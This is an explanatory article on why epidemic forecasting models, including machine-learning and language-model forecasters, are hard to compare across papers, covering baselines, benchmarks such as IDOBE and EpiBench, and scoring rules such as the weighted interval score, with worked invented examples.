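# Why machine-learning models that forecast epidemics are hard to compare without shared data and open code

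## What does it take to compare two epidemic forecasts fairly?

Epidemic forecasting uses data that health services have already collected to predict how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die in the coming weeks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency of the United States, has run an influenza forecasting exercise almost every year since 2013, now called FluSight. CDC says the uses of such forecasts include planning for staff and hospital beds and advising doctors on antiviral drugs. Research groups also publish their own models, many of which rely on machine learning, meaning that they learn patterns from past examples instead of following equations written by an epidemiologist.

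A paper that introduces a new model usually includes a table of results in which that model ranks first. When two papers each report that their own model is best, a reader can often conclude very little about which is better, even if both teams worked carefully. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of comparing models to the range of outcomes they predict and the variety of scores that modelers use.

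### One forecast from start to finish

US hospitals must report their laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions each week to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a CDC reporting system. On 2 December 2026, the reports ran through the week ending 28 November. Modelling teams fitted their models to this data by adjusting the models' internal numbers until the output matched past weeks, then submitted predictions. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives a combined range, based on 53 forecasts from 43 groups, of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions nationwide for the week ending 19 December.

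The forecast target is the quantity the teams try to predict, here weekly influenza admissions in one place. The forecast date is 2 December, and forecasters may use only what was known by then. The horizon is how far the predicted week is from the forecast date, but researchers count it in different ways. Under the FluSight rules that Kerr and colleagues describe, the week in progress has horizon 0, so the week ending 19 December has horizon 2. In *IDOBE*, a public collection of past outbreaks for testing models, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) count from the last observed week, so the same week is three weeks ahead.

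Once hospitals have reported the week of 19 December, anyone can score the forecast against the outcome. The reported outcome may still change as late reports arrive. On 2 December, fewer than 80% of hospitals had filed complete reports for the latest week in California, Texas, New York and the country as a whole.

Modelers first test a forecasting model on past data so that they don't have to wait a winter to learn how good it is. They fit the model to one part of the data, the training data, and score it on the rest, the test data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook on forecasting, explains that a model with enough parameters can always fit its training data perfectly, so a close fit doesn't show that it will forecast new data well. In a rolling test, the tester moves the forecast date forward one step at a time, gives the model only the earlier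 data at each step, and averages the errors.

A retrospective test uses outbreaks whose outcome is already on record. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) reports one in which three statistical models forecast COVID-19 admissions from October 2020 to September 2023, on the dates when real teams had submitted their forecasts. In a real-time, or prospective, test, forecasters submit their predictions before the outcome exists. Forecast hubs such as FluSight, public registries that collect forecasts in one format, make such tests possible. In the EPIFORGE checklist, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) ask authors to state which kind of test they ran, so that readers can judge whether the authors could have known the outcomes while building the model.

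### The kinds of model

A mechanistic model represents how a disease spreads, using equations that move people from susceptible to infected and then to recovery or hospital. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) applies one to influenza in California in late 2024. Reported hospital admissions for all four predicted weeks fell inside the model's 98% range. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four weeks in one state and a 98% range should contain nearly all outcomes. The model also ignores the shrinking number of susceptible people, so the paper applies it only to the start of the season.

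A statistical model extrapolates patterns in the series without modeling transmission. The standard example, ARIMA, computes the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. A machine-learning model, usually a neural network, learns from many stretches of past data to predict the coming weeks from the last few. A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many unrelated series, which a user applies to a new series with little or no further training. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models; the one FluSight publishes takes their median.

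Knowing which family a model belongs to helps little in predicting how well it will forecast. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of submissions in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. Statistical models generally did better in the older seasons, when the target was outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. Since the target became hospital admissions, no family has consistently led. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

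Papers that compare model families also disagree. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), large foundation-style models often did best on outpatient visits. On hospital admissions, with only three years of data, the best model that used admissions alone was TinyLSTM, a small version of an LSTM, which is a network that processes a series step by step and carries information forward. Adiga and colleagues also tested an LSTM, on a collection of 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. It scored 4.9 on a version of the weighted interval score, a measure for forecasts given as ranges, where lower is better. That was worse than three simpler feed-forward networks, which scored between 3.3 and 3.5.

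The tables in the two papers are not enough to determine whether an LSTM is a good choice for forecasting epidemics, because the papers studied different diseases, scaled their data differently and computed different scores.

### Errors and the last-value baseline

The simplest scores start from the forecast error, which is the observed value $y_t$ minus the forecast $\hat{y}_t$. Over $n$ forecasts the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

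$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the same unit as the data. For hospital admissions, an MAE of 30 means the forecasts missed by 30 admissions on average. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so one large miss raises it more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

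Whether 30 is good depends on how hard those weeks were to predict. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, held that a test needs reasonable alternatives to set the method against, and the cheapest alternative is the last-value baseline. It repeats the latest observed value $y_T$ at every horizon $h$:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h}=y_T$$

*Some simple forecasting methods*, from the same textbook, calls this baseline the naïve method. *modelimportance* (2026), an article on software for judging what each model adds to an ensemble, includes sample rows of the baseline in FluSight's format. In the forecasts dated 19 November 2022, the baseline for Massachusetts is 51 admissions in both the week ending 26 November and the week ending 10 December. A competing model, PSI-DICE, predicts 90 and then 159 for the same weeks.

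Here is an invented example with one-week-ahead forecasts over five weeks. The last figure before week 1 was 100 admissions.

| Week | Observed | Baseline forecast | Baseline error | Model A forecast | Model A error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 140 | 10 |
| 3 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 130 | 70 |
| 4 | 180 | 200 | −20 | 190 | −10 |
| 5 | 150 | 180 | −30 | 160 | −10 |

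The baseline's absolute errors add up to 150, so its MAE is 30. Its RMSE is the square root of 5,100/5, about 31.9. Model A has an MAE of 22 and an RMSE of about 32.6. The two scores rank the models differently because Model A's forecast for week 3 fell just as admissions jumped.

Now suppose that another paper tests a model B on the same five weeks, but makes all five forecasts on a single day before week 1. The baseline then predicts 100 for every week, its errors are 20, 50, 100, 80 and 50, and its MAE doubles to 60. If model B has an MAE of 40, its error is nearly twice model A's. Yet model B's error is a third lower than its baseline's, while model A's is only a little over a quarter lower. Neither paper contains a mistake, but model A's lower MAE is not a good reason to choose it.

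Real models do lose to the baseline. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested ensembles that give more weight to models with good recent scores. On national admissions in 2022–23, the baseline had a mean absolute error of 4,649, while the three weighted-mean ensembles had errors between 5,340 and 5,669. Two seasons later, the baseline's error was 6,698 and every ensemble's was 4,215 or lower. Testing only on the later season would have made weighted means look much better.

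### What has to be equal

Most of the conditions for a fair comparison appear in the checklist by Pollett and colleagues, but as things to disclose. Two papers can disclose everything and still differ on every line. For a fair comparison, both models need the same:

- Forecast target. Outpatient visits and hospital admissions produced different winners within a single paper above.
- Place. In 2024–25 the FluSight ensemble had an MAE of 4,103 on national admissions and 110 on those of states and territories, for the plain reason that a country has more patients than a state.
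- Period. The last-value baseline's national MAE was 3,369 in 2023–24 and 6,698 a year later, and the baseline's method had not changed.
- Horizon, counted in the same way. In the tests by Adiga and colleagues, ARIMA scored better than the LSTM one week ahead (4.0 against 4.5) and much worse four weeks ahead (9.1 against 5.4).
- Information available at the forecast date. Both models should get the figures as they stood on that day, before later corrections.
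- Preparation of the data. Teams fill gaps, drop odd values and rescale, each in its own way. Even a "week" varies: Fairchild, Tasseff and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological Data Challenges*, note that it runs from Sunday to Saturday in CDC's figures and from Monday to Sunday in Japan's. The date beside a count may mark the start of its week or the end, and a team that guesses wrong shifts the whole series by a week.
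- Score. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) gives the FluSight record of a model called InfluPaint. In 2024–25 it came first of 36 on MAE and 11th on relative WIS, which is a model's weighted interval score divided by that of a reference forecast.
- Tuning effort. Most models have settings that their users must choose, such as how many past weeks to feed in. A team that tries a hundred settings for its own model and takes its rival's defaults has mostly compared two amounts of work. Adiga and colleagues ran the same kind of automatic search for all their neural networks and picked the settings on separate validation data, which they used neither for training nor for the final test.

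Tuning is probably the hardest of these for outsiders to check, because papers seldom include unsuccessful attempts. Pollett and colleagues do ask authors how many models they considered at each stage of validation.

A model's rank also depends on which other models it is compared with. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) leaves rankings out of its comparison of accuracy measures for this reason, and because a rank hides the size of the errors. When a paper calls a model the best, it means the best of the models chosen for that paper. If the last-value baseline is not among them, readers cannot tell whether the best model was worth building.

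### Running someone else's model again

The direct way to make all these things equal is to run both models on the same data in the same test. Whoever publishes later then has to get the older model working.

Computational reproducibility means getting a paper's results again from its own data and code, while replication means testing its finding on new data, such as the next winter or another country. A model can pass either check and fail the other. Rerunning a badly designed test will give the same misleadingly good score every time, and a model whose results from three mild winters can be reproduced exactly may still forecast a severe one poorly.

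A fair comparison first requires reproducible results. Suppose team B rebuilds model A from its published description and gets a mean absolute error of 45 on team B's data, where B's own model gets 30. Model A may be weak on such data, or B's copy may have a bug or lack a setting that A's developers never wrote down. Team B could check its copy by running it on A's original data and comparing the error with A's published figure. If A's developers released neither data nor code, neither team B nor the readers of its paper can do this.

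A fair comparison depends on small details of the evaluation. Adiga and colleagues shuffle their outbreaks before splitting them into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, then average the scores over random batches of 100 test outbreaks. Their exact figures therefore depend on the shuffle as well as on the models. They put the data, trained models and evaluation scripts in a public repository so that others can work from the same materials. Armstrong listed replicating outputs as one of the four steps in evaluating any forecasting method, well before neural networks made replication laborious.

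A team that cannot rerun another team's model has two poor ways to compare against it. It can use the model's published score, which comes from different weeks and places, or it can rebuild the model and test a version that nobody outside the team has checked.

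## Can models tested on different outbreaks be compared?

Nobody can rank two models by errors measured on different outbreaks, because the size of an error depends on both the outbreak and the model. For example, if one paper tests model A on weekly influenza admissions in a large state and another tests model B in a small one, model A may have larger errors only because the large state has more admissions.

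| | Model A, large state | Model B, small state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the model | 40 | 10 |
| Mean absolute error of the last-value baseline, same weeks | 50 | 8 |
| Ratio of model to baseline | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Model B's error is a quarter of model A's, but hospitals in the small state would do better to repeat last week's figure than to use model B. That simple forecast misses by 8 admissions there, while model B misses by 10. Model A's error is a fifth lower than that of the simple forecast where model A was tested.

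Even errors reported in the same paper can be hard to compare. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning platform in which a large language model plans each analysis and software then picks one of more than 30 forecasting models. The platform's root mean squared error was 1.42 on data from China and 30.45 on data from the United States. The Chinese data are percentages of tests that were positive for respiratory infections, while the American data are case counts, so the two errors are in different units.

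### Some baselines are easier to beat than others

Dividing a model's error by that of the last-value baseline removes the unit and shows whether the model beats the baseline. Ranking papers by this ratio is unreliable, because how hard the baseline is to beat varies with the disease, the forecast horizon and the phase of the outbreak.

Some diseases barely change from month to month. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, collected monthly figures for diseases that doctors in China and the United States must report to the authorities. China had a median of 100,891 hepatitis B cases a month, and the middle half of months ranged from 93,289 to 109,930. For dengue, the median was 28 and the middle half ranged from 7 to 193. Last month's figure is usually a decent forecast for hepatitis B, but a poor one for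 dengue whenever a season starts or ends. A ratio of 0.95 on hepatitis B could therefore reflect better modelling than 0.60 on dengue.

The baseline also weakens as the forecast horizon grows. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PandemicLLM, a language model that predicts which of five categories, from substantial decrease to substantial increase, a US state's COVID-19 hospitalizations will fall into. The paper's simplest baseline bases its prediction on how the states were spread across those categories at the latest observation. Its accuracy was 47.1% one week ahead, higher than that of any of the four conventional models tested, but 34.3% three weeks ahead, lower than that of all four.

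The score of the largest version of PandemicLLM fell from 57.1% to 48.6% over the same horizons, but its lead over the simple model it was compared with grew from 10.0 to 14.3 percentage points. If one model's lead is measured at three weeks and another's at one week, the difference between them is partly due to the horizon.

The phase of the outbreak can distort a ratio even more. In another invented case, admissions rise by 20 a week for a month, then change by only 2 a week around the peak. A model that misses by 8 every week has a ratio of 0.4 during the rise and 4 around the peak. Two papers could therefore report ratios for the same model that differ by a factor of ten, if one tested it only during the rise and the other only around the peak.

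Some scores are already ratios. EpiGuard's developers also report the mean absolute scaled error, which in its usual form divides a model's error by the last-value baseline's average one-step error on the training data. They got 0.90 for the United States and 1.38 for China. The platform may forecast American data better, or the Chinese percentages may have moved less from week to week in the training years than in the test years. The score of 1.38 also doesn't show that the platform did worse than the last-value baseline, because the divisor comes from one-week steps in the training data and the forecasts extend to four weeks ahead in the test data.

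### Three papers that each use their own data

Governments and other bodies publish epidemic data in many formats, and *Creating a Discipline-specific Commons for Infectious Disease Epidemiology* (2023) describes how researchers must extract, clean and merge the data before using them. A team that has done this work for the diseases and places it cares about will naturally test its model there, so teams can produce results that aren't comparable without intending to.

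| Paper | Target | Place | Test period | Horizon | Rivals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Percentage of tests positive, five series | China | Last fifth of each weekly series | 4 weeks | Seven forecasting systems | Mean absolute scaled error, RMSE |
| Wei and colleagues | Cases of ten diseases | United States | Last fifth of each weekly series | 4 weeks | The same seven | The same two |
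| Wu and colleagues | Monthly cases and deaths, 32 diseases | China | November 2021 to February 2025 | Up to 40 months | ARIMA, ETS, TGARCH, EGARCH, XGBoost, LSTM | MAE, RMSE, mean absolute percentage error |
| Wu and colleagues | Monthly cases, 47 diseases | United States | May 2022 to December 2023 | Up to 20 months | The same six | The same three |
| Du and colleagues | Trend in COVID-19 hospitalizations, five categories | 50 US states | 16 weeks from September 2022 | 1 and 3 weeks | ARIMA, GRU, LSTM, bidirectional LSTM, previous-trend baseline | Accuracy and four scores for categories |

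No two rows have the same target, period and horizon, so a score in one row can't be compared with a score in another. The two American rows on notifiable diseases are the most similar, since both use cases that states report to CDC. But one evaluates forecasts of the next four weeks, and the other evaluates forecasts of up to 20 months from a single forecast date.

The other two papers don't report a measure comparable to PandemicLLM's accuracy. Anyone with the other models' numerical forecasts could sort them into PandemicLLM's five categories and score them the same way. PandemicLLM's forecasts can't be converted into numbers, because "moderate increase" doesn't give a number of patients.

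Two of the three papers include both ARIMA and an LSTM, but the two LSTMs are too different to serve as a common baseline. Wu and colleagues built theirs with one layer of 50 units, fixed its settings in advance, and had it predict monthly counts. The LSTM in the PandemicLLM paper sorts states into categories of weekly change. A model that beats one LSTM by a larger margin is therefore not necessarily better than a model that beats the other by a smaller one.

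Models in the same row of the table can be compared because they were tested on the same data. The papers also contain one useful comparison across rows. Wei and colleagues compared EpiGuard with seven other models, including a fine-tuned language model that they call Predict NIDs and credit to Wu and others. It appears to be the table's model for notifiable diseases. It came last in both countries, with a mean absolute scaled error of 2.27 against EpiGuard's 0.90 in the United States and 4.26 against 1.38 in China. In the paper by Wu and colleagues, the language model had a better average rank than all six models it was compared with across 111 forecasting tasks.

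Both results can be correct. The model's developers made it for monthly figures over long horizons, and EpiGuard's developers tested it on weekly figures over short ones. The model's six rivals in the original paper, which did not include the last-value baseline, were also weaker than their number suggests. Only the lead over XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, was statistically significant in the overall comparison. Two other rivals, TGARCH and EGARCH, are designed to model how much a series fluctuates. In the paper's set-up they assume a constant average, so each forecasts the same number for every month of the test. On intestinal infections, several of which peak every summer, the language model significantly beat only these two.

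Even two versions of the same paper can report figures that aren't comparable. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), the journal article on PandemicLLM, has a test period of 19 months, while the preprint's was 16 weeks. The longer period could explain any difference in accuracy, even if the model did not change.

### EpiBench and the demand to declare every choice

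The obvious remedy is to run every model on the same dataset. Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2021) proposed such a dataset for epidemics in *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting*, citing image recognition as the precedent. Researchers in that field had long tested their methods on ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs, and the best accuracy had risen from 51% to almost 90%.

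Srivastava and colleagues thought that epidemic forecasting lacked even clear names for its methods. Authors would report beating an SEIR model, a mechanistic model with an extra stage for exposed people. But the model's equations don't determine how to smooth the case counts or estimate the parameters, and both choices affect the forecast. The group compared such reports to claiming to have beaten "deep learning" without giving the network's structure or training method.

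Their definition of a method is strict. A method is a fixed function $\mathcal{M}$, and the forecast made on date $t_i$ must be

$$\mathcal{M}(D_i)$$

where $D_i$ is the data as they stood on that date. Nobody may adjust the output by hand, and nobody may program the function to switch techniques on a chosen date. Any change to the procedure, even to the number of days over which it smooths the data, creates a different method that needs its own entry.

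Srivastava and colleagues ran their own COVID-19 model twice, smoothing the data over 7 days in one version and 14 in the other. Many other teams' forecasts, including some from deep learning and Bayesian models, had errors between those of the two versions. The error could also change considerably with the day of the week on which they made a forecast. They tested only variants of their own model but expected others to behave similarly, because teams that all described their method as SEIR had published drastically different forecasts.

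If seven extra days of smoothing can matter more than the choice between regression and deep learning, we can't assume that models called LSTM in two different papers are equivalent. This is the strongest objection to comparing papers' results through a model that both papers name.

When Srivastava and colleagues wrote, the prototype was small, with three automatic methods from other teams alongside their own. They also imported more than 30 sets of forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and labelled these as the work of human experts, because teams could change their method or correct a forecast by hand from one week to the next. The prototype covered only COVID-19 cases and deaths in US states and counties, so a good result there could not show how a method would do on influenza.

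### What IDOBE contains

The IDOBE collection, which Adiga and colleagues released in April 2026, covers many more diseases. Its 10,799 outbreaks come from 248 locations.

| Disease | What the series counts | Outbreaks | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poliomyelitis | Cases | 2,442 | 1921–1971 |
| Measles | Cases | 1,517 | 1927–1997 |
| COVID-19 | Cases (981), hospitalizations (473) | 1,454 | 2020–2025 |
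| Scarlet fever | Cases | 1,333 | 1927–1967 |
| Smallpox | Cases | 1,324 | 1910–1949 |
| Diphtheria | Cases | 1,062 | 1927–1978 |
| Influenza-like illness | Share of outpatient visits | 867 | 2010–2025 |
| Influenza | Hospitalizations | 337 | 2020–2025 |
| Whooping cough | Cases | 251 | 1937–2015 |
| Rubella | Cases | 84 | 1966–1997 |
| RSV, a respiratory virus | Hospitalizations | 55 | 2023–2025 |
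| Typhoid fever | Cases | 48 | 1928–1963 |
| Chickenpox | Cases | 25 | 1972–1982 |

Nine of the 13 diseases come from Project Tycho, an archive of US disease reports that Wilbert van Panhuis developed. It holds weekly figures on 56 diseases from American cities, counties and states between 1888 and 2014, with many gaps and no unbroken record for any disease. Adiga and colleagues dropped the series that had too many missing weeks or no clear outbreaks, and filled the remaining gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values. COVID-19 cases come from Johns Hopkins University, and the remaining series from the CDC and the National Healthcare Safety Network.

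Researchers must split a long series into separate outbreaks before they can test a model on them. The software first smooths the series so that a single odd week doesn't look like a turning point. It then finds points where the smoothed curve stops falling and starts to rise, keeps those that also pass a curvature test, and treats the stretch between two such points as one outbreak. Adiga and colleagues discard stretches shorter than 8 weeks, which may be brief spikes, and those longer than 52 weeks, which may span several seasons. They add four weeks of data to each end of every outbreak.

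In IDOBE's rolling test, each model starts with at least eight weeks of data and forecasts the next four weeks at every step. Each forecast is given as 23 quantiles, the format that forecast hubs use. Forecasts are scored by the normalized weighted interval score, which is the weighted interval score divided by the value that health services recorded.

Adiga and colleagues ran 11 models in four families. Their materials are public, so anyone can run the same test on a new model. The scores reported in the three papers in the earlier table are not enough to do this.

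### Which models did best on IDOBE

The scores below are for the five models that best show how the ranking changes with the forecast horizon. Lower scores are better. ETS, or exponential smoothing, is a statistical method that gives recent weeks more weight. The multilayer perceptron is a plain feed-forward neural network, and N-BEATS and N-HiTS are more elaborate feed-forward networks. The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses attention, as language models do, to learn which past weeks matter.

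| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| N-BEATS | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| N-HiTS | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The plain perceptron scores worse than the other three neural networks on one-week forecasts but better on four-week forecasts. Its score hardly changes as the horizon lengthens, while N-BEATS's score worsens, rising by more than half. The transformer matches N-HiTS overall, but Adiga and colleagues judge the perceptron family the most robust because its members did consistently well before and after the peak.

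Before the peak, ETS did best, and the statistical models had a slight edge. After the peak, the Temporal Fusion Transformer did best. The statistical models' early edge is impressive because they had far less data to learn from. Adiga and colleagues fitted ARIMA and ETS afresh to each test outbreak, sometimes to only eight weekly values, while the neural networks had trained on about 6,500 other outbreaks. The study therefore compares two ways of using data as well as different kinds of model, and a statistical model that could also learn from past outbreaks might do better than either.

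All 11 models did worse on polio and smallpox than on influenza-like illness and influenza hospitalizations. Polio and smallpox may be harder to predict, but some of the gap could come from dividing each error by the recorded value. An error of 5 cases then counts as 2.5 when there were 2 cases and as 0.01 when there were 500, so a disease with many weeks of few cases tends to score badly.

The 11 models in IDOBE don't include the last-value baseline, so IDOBE doesn't yet show whether its best model beats that baseline. Adding it would take little work.

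### What one shared dataset cannot settle

IDOBE identifies outbreaks in hindsight, because a low point in a case series can be recognised only after cases rise again, and the smoothing that finds it uses the weeks on both sides. Every outbreak in the collection lasted at least eight weeks. A health department that sees three weeks of rising cases doesn't know whether they will turn into an outbreak or fade away, and IDOBE leaves out many of the rises that faded. Predicting growth too readily would therefore hurt a model's accuracy less on IDOBE than in real use.

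The random split between training and test outbreaks creates another difference from real use. A network tested on influenza in Ohio in one winter may have trained on the same winter in Indiana, or on later winters. Because four weeks are added at each end of an outbreak, consecutive outbreaks in one place also share eight weeks of data, and one may be in the training set while the other is in the test set. The split doesn't necessarily favour one network over another, but it makes their scores an optimistic guide to how they would do on future outbreaks.

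The average mostly represents American outbreaks, many of them decades old. The nine Project Tycho diseases account for 8,086 of the 10,799 outbreaks, about three quarters, and most of those are decades old. Polio and smallpox alone make up more than a third. Only the COVID-19 case counts include places outside the United States, so at least nine in ten outbreaks are American. The collection has no Ebola, dengue or cholera, though Adiga and colleagues give the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 as an example of the situation that needs better forecasting.

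Influenza hospitalizations, the target of CDC's current forecasting exercise, account for about 3% of the outbreaks, so they have little effect on an average over the whole collection. Suppose model X scores 3.0 on the other outbreaks and 6.0 on influenza, while model Y scores 3.2 and 3.0, where lower is better. X averages 3.09 and Y averages 3.19, so X ranks first, even though a hospital planning for flu season should choose Y.

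The rankings of real models do change with the data. Wei and colleagues also tested six time-series foundation models individually on their own data. Toto 2.0 had the lowest error in China. Moirai 2.0 had the lowest in the United States but ranked fifth of six in China on mean absolute scaled error. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Keshavamurthy, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in eight countries on six diseases that people can catch from animals, and found no model that was best for every combination of disease and place.

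EpiGuard picks a model separately for each series by testing its whole pool on the latest weeks and using the one with the best results. In China, this gave a mean absolute scaled error of 1.38, slightly worse than the 1.34 from using Toto 2.0 every time. In the United States, its error was slightly lower than that of any single foundation model. A few recent weeks can be too few to identify the right model.

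Users of IDOBE can instead filter the collection and score only the disease they care about. This is the better way to use it, but it leaves few outbreaks to test on. A fifth of the outbreaks are for testing, which gives roughly 67 for influenza hospitalizations and 11 for RSV. The 67 influenza outbreaks come from 50 states over about five years, and neighbouring states go through the same winters, so they amount to far fewer than 67 independent trials.

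The collection also treats each series separately and each outbreak as a single wave, and Adiga and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Models that use data from neighbouring places need a different test, such as *EpiCastBench* (2026), a later benchmark for forecasting several series together.

Even when models are tested on the same data, their ranking depends on the score used. Adiga and colleagues also computed a normalized mean squared error, which uses only the middle value of the forecast range. ETS was the best of the 11 models on that score across all horizons, but the same forecasts ranked ninth on the normalized weighted interval score.

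## Which score should decide, and what do accuracy, sensitivity and precision measure?

Each score measures something different, so a model's rank can change from one score to another. ETS ranked so differently on the two scores because the weighted interval score (WIS) also depends on the range around the middle value. Adiga and colleagues report a third score, the mean absolute percentage error, on which ETS came seventh of the 11 models.

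### Scores for a single number

Suppose a forecaster thinks next week's admissions are equally likely to be 30, 60 or 150, and must submit one number. The table gives the average error for three possible submissions.

| Number submitted | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 43% |
| 60 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 53% |
| 80 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 82% |

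Each column has a different winner, although the forecaster's beliefs never change. The mean absolute error (MAE) is lowest for the median, 60. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is lowest for the mean, 80, because squaring makes the possible jump to 150 matter more. The percentage error divides each miss by the observed value:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t}$$

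The expected percentage error is lowest for a forecast of 30, the smallest outcome the forecaster considers possible. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage, so a team that wants a low percentage error has an incentive to forecast low. But a hospital that prepared for 30 admissions would run short in two weeks out of three.

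A model trained to minimize squared errors also has an advantage in a test that uses squared errors. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026), a paper on combining models, acknowledges that rankings of single-number forecasts can depend on the error measure. It reports RMSE because that matches the squared errors used to fit its models. This choice is consistent, but it would put a rival model trained on absolute errors at a disadvantage.

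Percentage errors are unreliable when counts are small. If a model predicts 4 admissions for a county that records 1, the error is 300%. If it predicts 700 for a state that records 1,000, the error is 30%. The average is 165%, and nearly all of it comes from the county, where the model was off by only three admissions. When a county records no admissions, the formula divides by zero, so the team has to drop that week or make up a rule that other papers may not use.

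The mean absolute scaled error divides the forecast's average error by the average week-to-week change in the training data, so a single week with no cases isn't a problem. But the divisor can be close to zero. If a district reported one dengue case in the middle of 20 weeks of training data, the count rose by one and fell by one over 19 steps, so the divisor is 2/19, or about 0.11. A forecast that misses by 3 cases then has a scaled error of 28.5. If the district reported no cases in training, the divisor is zero and the score is undefined. Such series are common enough that EpiCastBench leaves out some scores because of zeros.

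### A score for a range

A hospital can't judge from a single-number forecast how far admissions might exceed it. Forecast hubs therefore collect quantiles, values that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with a stated probability. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 10% and 90% quantiles are the ends of an 80% prediction interval.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), by Bracher, Ray, Gneiting and Reich, explains how to score forecasts given as intervals. Several earlier forecasting challenges had used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. That score needs a full probability distribution, but the COVID-19 hubs collected only quantiles.

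Take an interval from $l$ to $u$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, so that $\alpha$ is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is the width plus a penalty when the outcome $y$ falls outside:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

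With no intervals ($K = 0$), the WIS equals the absolute error of the median, which is why researchers describe it as an extension of the absolute error to ranges.

In an invented example, two forecasts each have a median of 100 and one 80% interval, so $K=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The wide interval runs from 70 to 140 and the narrow one from 90 to 110. The outcome is 105 in an ordinary week and 160 in a surge.

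| Forecast | Outcome | Width | Penalty | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 105 | 70 | 0 | 70 | (2.5 + 7) / 1.5 = 6.3 |
| Narrow | 105 | 20 | 0 | 20 | (2.5 + 2) / 1.5 = 3.0 |
| Wide | 160 | 70 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 270 | (30 + 27) / 1.5 = 38.0 |
| Narrow | 160 | 20 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 520 | (30 + 52) / 1.5 = 54.7 |

When one week in ten is a surge, the narrow forecast has the better (lower) average WIS, 8.2 against 9.5. When three in ten are, the wide forecast does better, with 15.8 against 18.5. They tie when one week in six is a surge. A paper that tested these two models on mild winters would therefore rank them in the opposite order from a paper that tested them during a pandemic, even if both used the WIS. The two forecasts have the same MAE because they have the same median.

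The WIS is a proper score, which means forecasters get their best expected score by submitting what they really believe. Percentage errors lack this property, as the example with 30, 60 and 150 shows. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn that dividing a forecast by the value observed later can also make a score improper. IDOBE's normalized WIS divides by that value, so it may favour models that tend to predict low.

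IDOBE's neural networks have another advantage on the WIS, which is a weighted sum of quantile errors. Adiga and colleagues trained them to minimize errors at many quantiles, while the ranges for ARIMA and ETS came from assuming that errors follow a bell curve. This difference probably explains part of the gap between ETS's ranks on squared error and the WIS.

Even the formula varies in print. Adiga and colleagues omit the brackets around the interval score, as does *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, so the weight $\alpha/2$ applies to the width but not to the penalty for a miss. This is probably a typo, which anyone can check in IDOBE's public scripts. But a team that copied the printed formula into its own code would penalise a miss of an 80% interval ten times as heavily as intended. In the example above, the wide forecast would then win even with one surge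 week in ten.

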